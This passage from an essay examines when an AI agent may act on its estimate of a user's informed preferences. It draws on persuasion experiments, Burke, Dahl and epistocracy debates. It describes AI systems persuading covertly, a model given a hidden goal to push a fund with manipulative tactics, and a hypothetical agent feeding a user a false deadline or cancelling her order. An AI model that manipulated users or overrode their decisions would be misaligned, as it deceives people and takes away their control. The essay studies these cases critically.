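These examples assume that an assistant can change people, and recent experiments have measured how much. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side on a 100-point scale than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who began by disagreeing. Among those contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

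Psychological technique mattered relatively little. Models moved people most, by 10.6 points, when told to supply facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. On average, 16% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with almost 30% in the most persuasive conditions. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information and 78% of the time otherwise. But the false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. More likely, people respond to a large number of relevant claims, and models get a larger share wrong when they make so many. If so,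 an agent that was forbidden to lie would keep most of its persuasive power, including its power to persuade Dana by choosing which true things to tell her.

The models in that study are now old, and later work suggests stronger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people didn't know whether they were talking to an AI or a human expert, and the AI persuaded them more than the experts did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured real choices, such as whether to sign a petition, and found sizable effects on behaviour as well as opinion.

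Akbulut and colleagues tested something close to Dana's decision. In nine studies on politics, health and finance, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a steady fund and a risky one. The model and the cards both favoured one of the funds. One version of the model had a hidden goal of promoting that fund and was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. Another had the same goal but was not told to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone.

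Both versions were better than the cards at getting people to switch funds and to stake bonus money on their new choice, with no significant difference between the two versions on these measures. The manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held. In the political conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% for the other version, yet it was no more persuasive. On some health questions, the manipulative version had an advantage. So an agent with a hidden goal can get people to move their money while making little use of the tactics a safety test would look for.

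In everyday use the effects may be much smaller. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This shifted users' views by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely detectable. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical referendum, the first shift would make a difference of about 1 percentage point and the second about 21.

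Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. But even the people who heard its arguments shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained discussion.

Dana has less protection than those voters, because her order brings up the subject and her agent can discuss it at length. In a side experiment closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced view or quietly presented social media favorably. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

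Influence on this scale isn't always bad. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, and a real person like Bob might benefit from such a conversation.

### Whether an informed person would object

Defenders of the standard can reply that it never permitted manipulation. It tells an agent to do what an informed Dana would want, and she would care about how the agent treats her as well as where her money goes. People who learn that an adviser invented a deadline usually object, even if it saved them money. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that people can foresee a situation in which they are happily manipulated, and reject it now.

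This reply works only if the informed Dana knows what the agent did. If the agent imagines a Dana who has read the filing but doesn't know that the deadline was false, she will have nothing to object to. The relevant facts therefore have to include the agent's conduct and everything it left out.

Even then, her other preferences can outweigh her objection. Suppose she would give up $3,000 to avoid being lied to. A lie that saved her $2,000 would be wrong by the standard, but one that saved her $10,000 would be right. The reply therefore gives the agent a strong reason not to manipulate people but doesn't prohibit it. Some people would also welcome a trick, like the man who asks his wife to set his alarm clock ten minutes fast. Allowing that seems correct because he asked for it.

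A harder problem is that the agent also has to estimate whether Dana would object. The reply isn't circular as a claim about Dana, since whether she would mind being lied to doesn't depend on what her agent believes. But it is close to circular as a safeguard, because an agent that underestimates her ability to cope with bad news may conclude both that she needs steering and that she would forgive it.

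Suppose an agent is wrong about what users want in 10% of cases and wrong about whether they would object in 10% of cases. If the errors were independent, they would occur together in only 1% of cases, and checking for an objection would catch 90% of the agent's mistakes about what users want. But if both errors come from the same mistaken belief about the user, they could occur together in all of the 10%, and the check would catch none of those mistakes.

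Selecting which facts Dana gets makes the check unreliable in the same way, since an imagined Dana who has read only frightening material will be grateful for the rescue. If the agent has changed Dana herself, the check fails even when the agent estimates her reaction perfectly, because she really doesn't object any more.

The standard can avoid this problem if Dana's objection doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. Dana can say in advance which kinds of influence she accepts, and where she hasn't, the agent can presume that she objects. It can also ask whether its method would still work if she knew about it. Telling her about the loan passes this test because it would still work if she knew exactly why the agent was telling her. The false deadline fails, and so does a one-sided selection of facts, which works only while she is unaware of what is missing. Velez and colleagues point out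 that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could help enforce such a rule by looking for it.

A defender who accepts this rule adds to the standard, because the agent must not trick Dana even when its best estimate is that she would thank it for doing so. The addition is reasonable, like the limit on helping her harm a colleague, but it doesn't follow from her informed preferences.

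### Disclosure and reversal

Another reply is that an agent may influence people if it tells them it is doing so and they can undo the result. Disclosure does help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before talking to a model that tried to change their minds. In one of its studies, some participants also learned about that model's specific motives. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a more detailed disclosure, an interface that labels an agent's manipulative tactics and charts them over the whole conversation.

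But people can notice persuasion and still give way to it. Participants in the openly persuasive conversation about basic income were far more likely than others to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, yet their views shifted about ten times as much as those of participants in the covert version. Nothing went wrong if they were weighing its arguments, but if the sheer number of claims overwhelmed them, knowing the chatbot's purpose wasn't enough. Dana would need to know both that her agent favoured the fund and which facts it had left out.

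Purchases are easier to reverse than changes in people, who may not want to change back. Dana can sell the fund next week and buy her firm's shares, perhaps at a small loss. She has no similar way to restore her loyalty, and she wouldn't ask for it back. Bob the conspiracy theorist might never press an undo button even if he had one.

### Judging the whole course of change

Some researchers accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and try to set limits on how. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several constraints on that process. One of them, reflective endorsement, applies to the whole course of events, τ, which includes what the system did and how the person's beliefs and preferences changed along the way:

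*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here θ_T represents the person's preferences at the end, *D* measures how dissatisfied they are when they look back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows. Dana might be content with her investment but still resent a year of slanted stories, and the agent would then fail the rule.

The constraint is weak because it relies on θ_T, the preferences the user has after the system has changed them. Bob the conspiracy theorist approves of every step that made him one, so his dissatisfaction is zero and the constraint permits the whole process. Reflective endorsement alone therefore has the same flaw as the final objective.

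Kanwal and Tran don't rely on it alone. A constraint they call epistemic integrity forbids a system from making the factual beliefs that affect a person's preferences less accurate on average. This would protect Bob and sometimes Dana. Suppose the firm has a 10% chance of default and she thinks it is 2%. If the agent's frightening selection raises her estimate to 40%, her error grows from 8 points to 30, and the agent breaks the rule. If the selection raises it only to 15%, her error shrinks to 5 points and the agent complies, although it has turned her against the managers by hiding their pay cuts.

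A further constraint might rule that out. It limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. But it restricts the size and speed of a change, not the method. If Dana learned that the managers had emptied the pension fund, her loyalty might rightly vanish within a minute. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline or the limits, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction.

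The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a simpler test, which requires people to approve of a nudge both before and after it. As Carroll and colleagues report, Paul and Sunstein apply the "as judged by themselves" test after the nudge, and Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated people into approving. Ted's cigarette packets pass Pettigrew's test because he already wanted to quit, but Bob's conspiracy content fails because he would have refused it at the start.

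If Pettigrew's test applied to everything an agent does, however, people could veto information they need. If Dana replies that she doesn't want to hear about the filing, her earlier self has refused, and the agent is back to serving an uninformed preference. The test is better suited to attempts to change what people care about than to attempts to tell them something true. Dana's agent could offer her the filing without her prior approval, but it shouldn't try to weaken her loyalty unless she has asked it to. Her loyalty might still fade as she thinks about what she has read. The agent would also have to tell her about the pay cuts, to make sure it hasn't caused this through its choice of facts.

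## Whether an estimate of informed preferences gives authority to act

Suppose Dana's agent has never tricked her and correctly estimates that she would cancel her order if she read the filing. Being right about this doesn't by itself entitle the agent to cancel the order. A man married for forty years may know exactly how his wife will vote, but he can't cast her ballot.

People who use AI agents seem to make a similar distinction between being right and having permission. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that when students regretted delegating to a general-purpose agent, they objected to unauthorised actions rather than incorrect output. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults considered 45 everyday and work scenarios. Their written answers tended to favour letting AI do much of the work while a person kept the final say. These attitudes don't settle who has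 the right to decide. Political theorists have argued about that for centuries in the case of representatives who know more than the voters, a position much like that of Dana's agent.

### Burke's trustee

In 1774, Bristol elected two members of Parliament who disagreed about whether they should defer to voters. One thought his will should give way to theirs. The other, Edmund Burke, argued in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a representative owes voters his judgement as well as his hard work, and "betrays, instead of serving you" if he sacrifices that judgement to their opinion. He promised to give their wishes great weight and to put their interests before his own, but he rejected binding instructions.

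Burke argued that members of Parliament hear the debate while voters may be hundreds of miles away, so voters' instructions would settle a question before anyone had discussed it. He added that a member must serve the whole nation, even against the local interest of Bristol, his own constituency.

Only part of Burke's argument applies to Dana's agent. The agent works for her, not for a nation, so it has no general good to weigh against her wishes. It has read the filing and she hasn't, which resembles Burke's advantage over his voters in Bristol, but it can usually send her the filing in seconds. Burke also conceded that if government were simply a matter of will, the voters' will should come first. How much Dana wants to risk out of loyalty is largely a matter of will. Burke was talking about legislation, so applying his argument here is an inference, but it seems to leave that part of the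 decision to her.

Burke also didn't claim that Bristol would agree with him if it were better informed. The Great Thinkers' *The Concept of Representation* explains that he thought most people couldn't govern themselves and that a "natural aristocracy" should discover what was best for the nation. He even held that Parliament could "virtually" represent Birmingham, which elected nobody. The informed Dana is a little like Birmingham, in that the agent acts in her name but only the actual Dana can complain or dismiss it.

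Burke's good judgement didn't entitle him to go on representing Bristol's voters once they no longer wanted him. They could dismiss him, and they more or less did. According to an introduction to his speech, he went against his constituents on several issues and was probably right, but by 1780 he had annoyed them so much that he couldn't win. He withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

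### An explanation the person can assess

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought both sides of this dispute were partly right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wanted to preserve the tension between delegate and trustee instead of resolving it. In her view, representatives need room to act independently of their constituents' wishes, but constituents must be able to authorise them and hold them to account. She also thought that a representative who is persistently at odds with constituents' wishes owes them a good explanation of why those wishes conflict with their interest.

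Dana's agent would fail Pitkin's condition if it blamed a technical fault for an unfilled order. It would also fail if it could only cite its own estimate, such as "My model is 92% sure that you would cancel," because even an accurate figure gives Dana nothing to weigh. An explanation such as "The firm may default, and you told me these savings are for rent if you lose your job" gives her two claims she can check. Pitkin was writing about politicians, though, and didn't consider such a case.

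### Dahl on interests and who should judge them

In *Democracy and its critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl came close to accepting informed preferences as the standard for what is good for people. He held that a person's interest is whatever they would choose with the fullest attainable understanding of what it would be like to live with that choice and with the main alternatives. He still rejected "guardianship", the idea that a knowledgeable minority should govern, after spending two chapters on it.

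Dahl's definition of a person's interest leaves open who should judge it. He presumed that adults are the best judges of their own interests unless there is a compelling case to the contrary. He also held that a democracy must give citizens adequate and equal opportunities to work out which choice would serve them, because ignorant people can judge badly. If people fall short of the understanding they could attain, he would help them attain it and then count their votes. Replacing their votes with the decisions of guardians would leave them as ignorant as before and without the power to correct the guardians' mistakes.

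Dahl distinguished letting experts make some decisions from giving up final control over the important ones. This was his answer to the objection a supporter of guardianship might raise, that people already defer to experts such as surgeons. A patient can let a surgeon choose the stitches and still refuse the operation. Likewise, Dana can let her agent choose which account to pay from without letting it decide whether to invest her savings.

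In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko considers three further arguments from Dahl: that ordinary people are at least as competent as an elite in matters of moral truth, that an elite that knew the truth wouldn't act on it unless the people controlled it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects all three because governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. That is surely true, but it doesn't remove the need for control. The company behind Dana's agent may understand default risk far better than she does but also earn a commission on the fund it recommends.

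### Models that would correct people's votes

Some theorists have gone further than Dahl and proposed using statistical estimates of enlightened preferences in government. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij has suggested a "modelled democracy", in which everyone would vote and a statistical model would then estimate from the votes what the public would have chosen if it had known more.

The philosopher Jason Brennan described a similar "simulated oracle" in the Los Angeles Times (2016). Citizens would say which candidates and policies they support, take a test of basic political knowledge and give their demographic details. A statistician would calculate what a demographically identical but better-informed public would want, and the government could enact that instead. Brennan presents this as one form of epistocracy, a system that gives knowledgeable citizens more political power.

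The main argument for both proposals is that nobody loses the right to vote. If only people who passed a test could vote, the electorate would be richer and whiter than the country, whereas the oracle keeps every group at its actual size. In *As We Like It*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023) make a stronger claim about the estimates, arguing that people's real preferences are their informed ones. Since privileged people tend to know more about politics, they are better at expressing their real preferences, so taking everyone's votes at face value favours them.

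But people can lose their influence even if they still get to vote. *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* (López-Guerra, 2021) describes the oracle as replacing the votes of people who fail the test with those of people in the same group who pass. Suppose 1,000 renters vote on a new tax and only 100 of them pass. If 60 of the 100 support the tax, the oracle records 600 renters in favour and 400 against. The other 900 count towards the size of the group, but they could all have voted against the tax without changing that result. A more complex model might use some information from their votes, but it would still overrule many of them.

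The result also depends on how the modeller draws the groups. This invented example divides the same renters by age:

| Renters | Passed the test | Of those, in favour | Recorded in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 older | 80 | 56 (70%) | 210 |
| 700 younger | 20 | 4 (20%) | 140 |
| **All 1,000, divided by age** | 100 | 60 | **350** |
| **All 1,000, as one group** | 100 | 60 (60%) | **600** |

The tax wins or loses among renters depending on whether the model includes age, although nobody has changed their vote. An unscrupulous modeller could try thousands of versions and keep one that produces the winner they want. A reader commenting on Ahlstrom-Vij's Cardiff University post *How to vote well* (2019) called this danger "conceptual gerrymandering".

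López-Guerra points out that someone could rig the knowledge test too, though he thinks his own alternative faces a similar risk. He would choose a random sample of citizens before each election, inform them about the options, and let only them vote. Brennan doubts that a few days of instruction could teach people enough economics. López-Guerra replies that voters don't need to become economists, just as a parent who consults several neurologists can decide about a child's brain surgery without becoming one. Most citizens would lose their vote in any given election, which is a serious drawback, but those who did vote would interpret the facts for themselves. The same reply applies to Dana, who can learn what a default would do to her shares without studying accounting.

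Even when a model is built honestly, its estimate of the effects of knowledge may include the effects of traits it doesn't measure. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, add that some of these traits, such as partisan zeal, may make people vote worse, so the simulated electorate could make worse choices than the real one. Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, responds that uninformed voters also have biases, so the objection gives no reason to expect democracy to decide better either. If both sides are right, nobody can show that one electorate would decide better than the other, and the case for universal suffrage must rest on something other than accuracy.

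### One estimate, three uses

Ahlstrom-Vij's work shows that much depends on how someone uses an estimate. In the Cardiff post, he offers British voters an online tool that estimates how an informed person with their demographic profile would vote. Voters can factor the answer into their decision or ignore it, so it serves as advice and leaves their authority intact.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen conclude that politicians should hesitate before treating the result of the 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union as the people's definitive will. In the referendum, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen used a 2017 survey of about 2,000 people to simulate an electorate that could answer six general questions about politics correctly, as 26% of the sample did. Support for leaving fell to 41.3%, or to 42.2% when the model also took party loyalty into account.

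Modelled democracy would go further and act on the estimate. Applied to the referendum, it would have kept Britain in the European Union after a majority voted to leave. Even if the simulation were accurate, many Leave voters would reasonably have felt that someone had taken the decision from them. A government that trusted the estimate could have published it, explained what people had misunderstood, and asked them to vote again. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen don't recommend this, but it fits their advice better than overruling the vote.

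Dana's agent has the same options. It can tell her it expects she would cancel, hold the order until she confirms it, or cancel the order without asking her. The estimate could be equally accurate in all three cases, but she would need to have given the agent far more power for it to cancel the order than for it to tell her what it expects.

### When those who know better follow opinion anyway

Letting someone act on better knowledge helps only if they will do so. Maskin and Tirole's model of pandering shows why an official might not, and a simplified version shows how her choice depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose an official knows that the unpopular policy is better. Let *G* be the satisfaction she gets from choosing well, *B* the value of re-election, and *q* the chance that voters see the result before they vote. If they see it, they re-elect her only if she chose well; otherwise,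 they re-elect her only if she chose the popular policy.

Value of the better policy = *G* + *qB*

Value of the popular policy = (1 − *q*)*B*

The official chooses the better policy if *q*, the chance that voters learn the result in time, is greater than (1 − *G*/*B*)/2, where *G* is how much she values choosing well and *B* is how much she values re-election. If *G* is 4 and *B* is 10, *q* must be more than 30%. If she cares only about re-election, *G* is zero and *q* must be more than 50%.

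Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001), in *Leadership and Pandering*, add that a president's incentive to pander depends on how close the election is. A president with a big lead can lose only if a policy visibly fails, and one who is far behind can win only if a policy visibly succeeds, so both do best by choosing the policy they think will work. A president in a close race is more tempted to pander, provided voters are unlikely to learn the policy's result before they vote.

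These models suggest how to train an AI assistant, although none was developed for that purpose. With instant thumbs-up ratings, *q* is close to zero. Hindsight ratings raise it, which fits Liang and colleagues' finding that such ratings made a chatbot more useful to shoppers. Training on ratings alone resembles the case where *G* is zero, so users would have to know the result for more than half of their ratings. In the trial of the browser extension BITE, users gave follow-up ratings for only 39% of conversations, although developers could count those ratings more heavily. Training also has no equivalent of a big lead or a safe seat, because every rating can influence the model.

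### Why better-informed voters can be worse off

If Dahl is right, the obvious remedy for ignorance is to inform people, though this can leave them worse off. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) shows that this can happen to voters because politicians change their behaviour when voters know more.

In one of their models, a voter's ideal policy is 0. A moderate politician always chooses 0, while an extremist prefers another policy, such as 1. The voter's loss is the square of the policy's distance from 0. An informed voter sees the policy itself, while an uninformed voter sees only how well off she is, which also depends on luck. After one term, the voter either keeps the incumbent or elects a challenger, who may be an extremist on the other side.

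An extremist compromises when the voter is uninformed, because a milder policy improves her chances of re-election without revealing that she is an extremist. When the voter is informed, any policy other than 0 reveals it, so she must either imitate a moderate completely or give up on re-election and do what she likes. The table shows the model's solution for invented values, in which half of all politicians are extremists, luck has a standard deviation of 1, and the first term gets three times the weight of the second.

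| | Extremist's policy in the first term | Voter's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Voter doesn't see the policy | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Voter sees it, but politicians don't adjust | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Voter sees it and politicians adjust | 1 | 0.44 |

If politicians don't change their behavior, more information helps the voter because she can remove every extremist. Once they respond to what she knows, she is worse off than when she knew less. If the second term mattered more, extremists would imitate moderates, which would give her a better policy now but make extremists harder to identify. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that facts about voters alone can't show how well a democracy works. They don't conclude that ignorance is good.

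The simulated oracle faces the same difficulty, because it estimates what people would want if they knew more about the politicians and policies they have now. If governments enacted those estimates, parties would start aiming their campaigns at the people who pass the test. Assistants might also change the world they advise on, though the model wasn't built for that case. If thousands of agents cancelled share orders whenever a firm admitted that it might default, firms would have a strong reason to word such warnings as vaguely as the law allowed. The agents would then have less information to act on the following year, even if each had been right about its own user.

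### How far an assistant resembles a representative

Fulay and colleagues trace their distinction between delegate and trustee models to Burke. The table compares elected representatives with assistants on five points that affect how much independence each should have. These comparisons are inferences that neither Fulay's team nor the democratic theorists make.

| | Elected representative | AI assistant |
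|---|---|---|
| **Removal** | Voters can remove them at the next election | The user can often leave at any time, if she notices a problem |
| **Publicity** | Speeches and votes are usually on record | The user normally sees only her own case |
| **Rivals** | Opponents gain by exposing mistakes | Often nobody is looking for them |
| **Whom they serve** | Many people who disagree | Often one person, whom it can ask |
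| **Speed** | Often months of debate | Often seconds |

Dana can remove her assistant without waiting years for an election, which seems to be a reason to trust it, but she first has to know that something is wrong. Bristol's voters knew where they disagreed with Burke because he acted in public and told them what to expect. Dana may also find it hard to leave if the agent comes with her brokerage account.

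Private decisions make some problems invisible to any one user. In a study by Fulay and colleagues, when models voted as trustees, their votes drifted towards the models' own default views. A person who saw only the vote cast for her would probably not notice the drift, especially if the vote came with a sensible explanation of her interests, because it shows up only when someone compares many votes.

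*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that personalising an agent can make it seem to represent the user's interests, although its developer's training still guides it in ways the user can't see. It adds that people may examine an agent's reasons less closely when the agent acts for them directly. An explanation to Dana alone therefore isn't enough. Developers could also publish how often their agents depart from users' orders and in which direction, and a second agent from a rival company could review the first one's decisions, partly filling the role of a political opponent.

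The case for overruling uninformed voters is weaker when applied to an agent that serves one person. In the Los Angeles Times, Brennan argues that voters stay ignorant because a single vote almost never changes the result, so learning economics to vote well isn't worth the effort. Dana's order will certainly affect her savings, which gives her a good reason to read what her agent sends. Bad votes also impose bad laws on everyone else, whereas a bad investment mostly hurts Dana and anyone who depends on her. Someone could therefore accept Brennan's whole case for the simulated oracle and still think Dana should decide what to do with her own money.

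One person can, however, authorise an agent much more precisely than an electorate can authorise a politician. Dana might allow her agent to hold orders, reduce them by up to half, or choose all her investments. Within those limits, an estimate of her informed preferences is very useful for deciding how the agent should use its power. Relatives who decide for unconscious patients are in a similar position. The law or the patient gives them the authority, and their knowledge of the patient guides how they use it. A stranger who could predict more accurately what the patient would want wouldn't gain the right to decide, though the relatives would be wise to listen to him.

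If Dana is on a flight and left no instructions about bad news, the agent must either do something she didn't clearly authorise or place an order it thinks she would cancel. The estimate can then help excuse what Berlin would insist on calling overriding her. The excuse is strongest for the smallest step that keeps her choice open, which is probably to hold the order, message her at once, and place it when she lands if she still wants it. Buying a diversified fund would need much more justification, since she never asked for one. If she had told the agent to place the order whatever it found, even holding it would be hard to defend.

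An agent needs a stricter limit than a politician because it acts faster. A member of Parliament may take years to become persistently at odds with the voters, who can object along the way. An agent that makes 200 choices a day could depart from Dana's wishes dozens of times before she reads its first explanation. After overriding her once, it should therefore wait for her answer before overriding her again.
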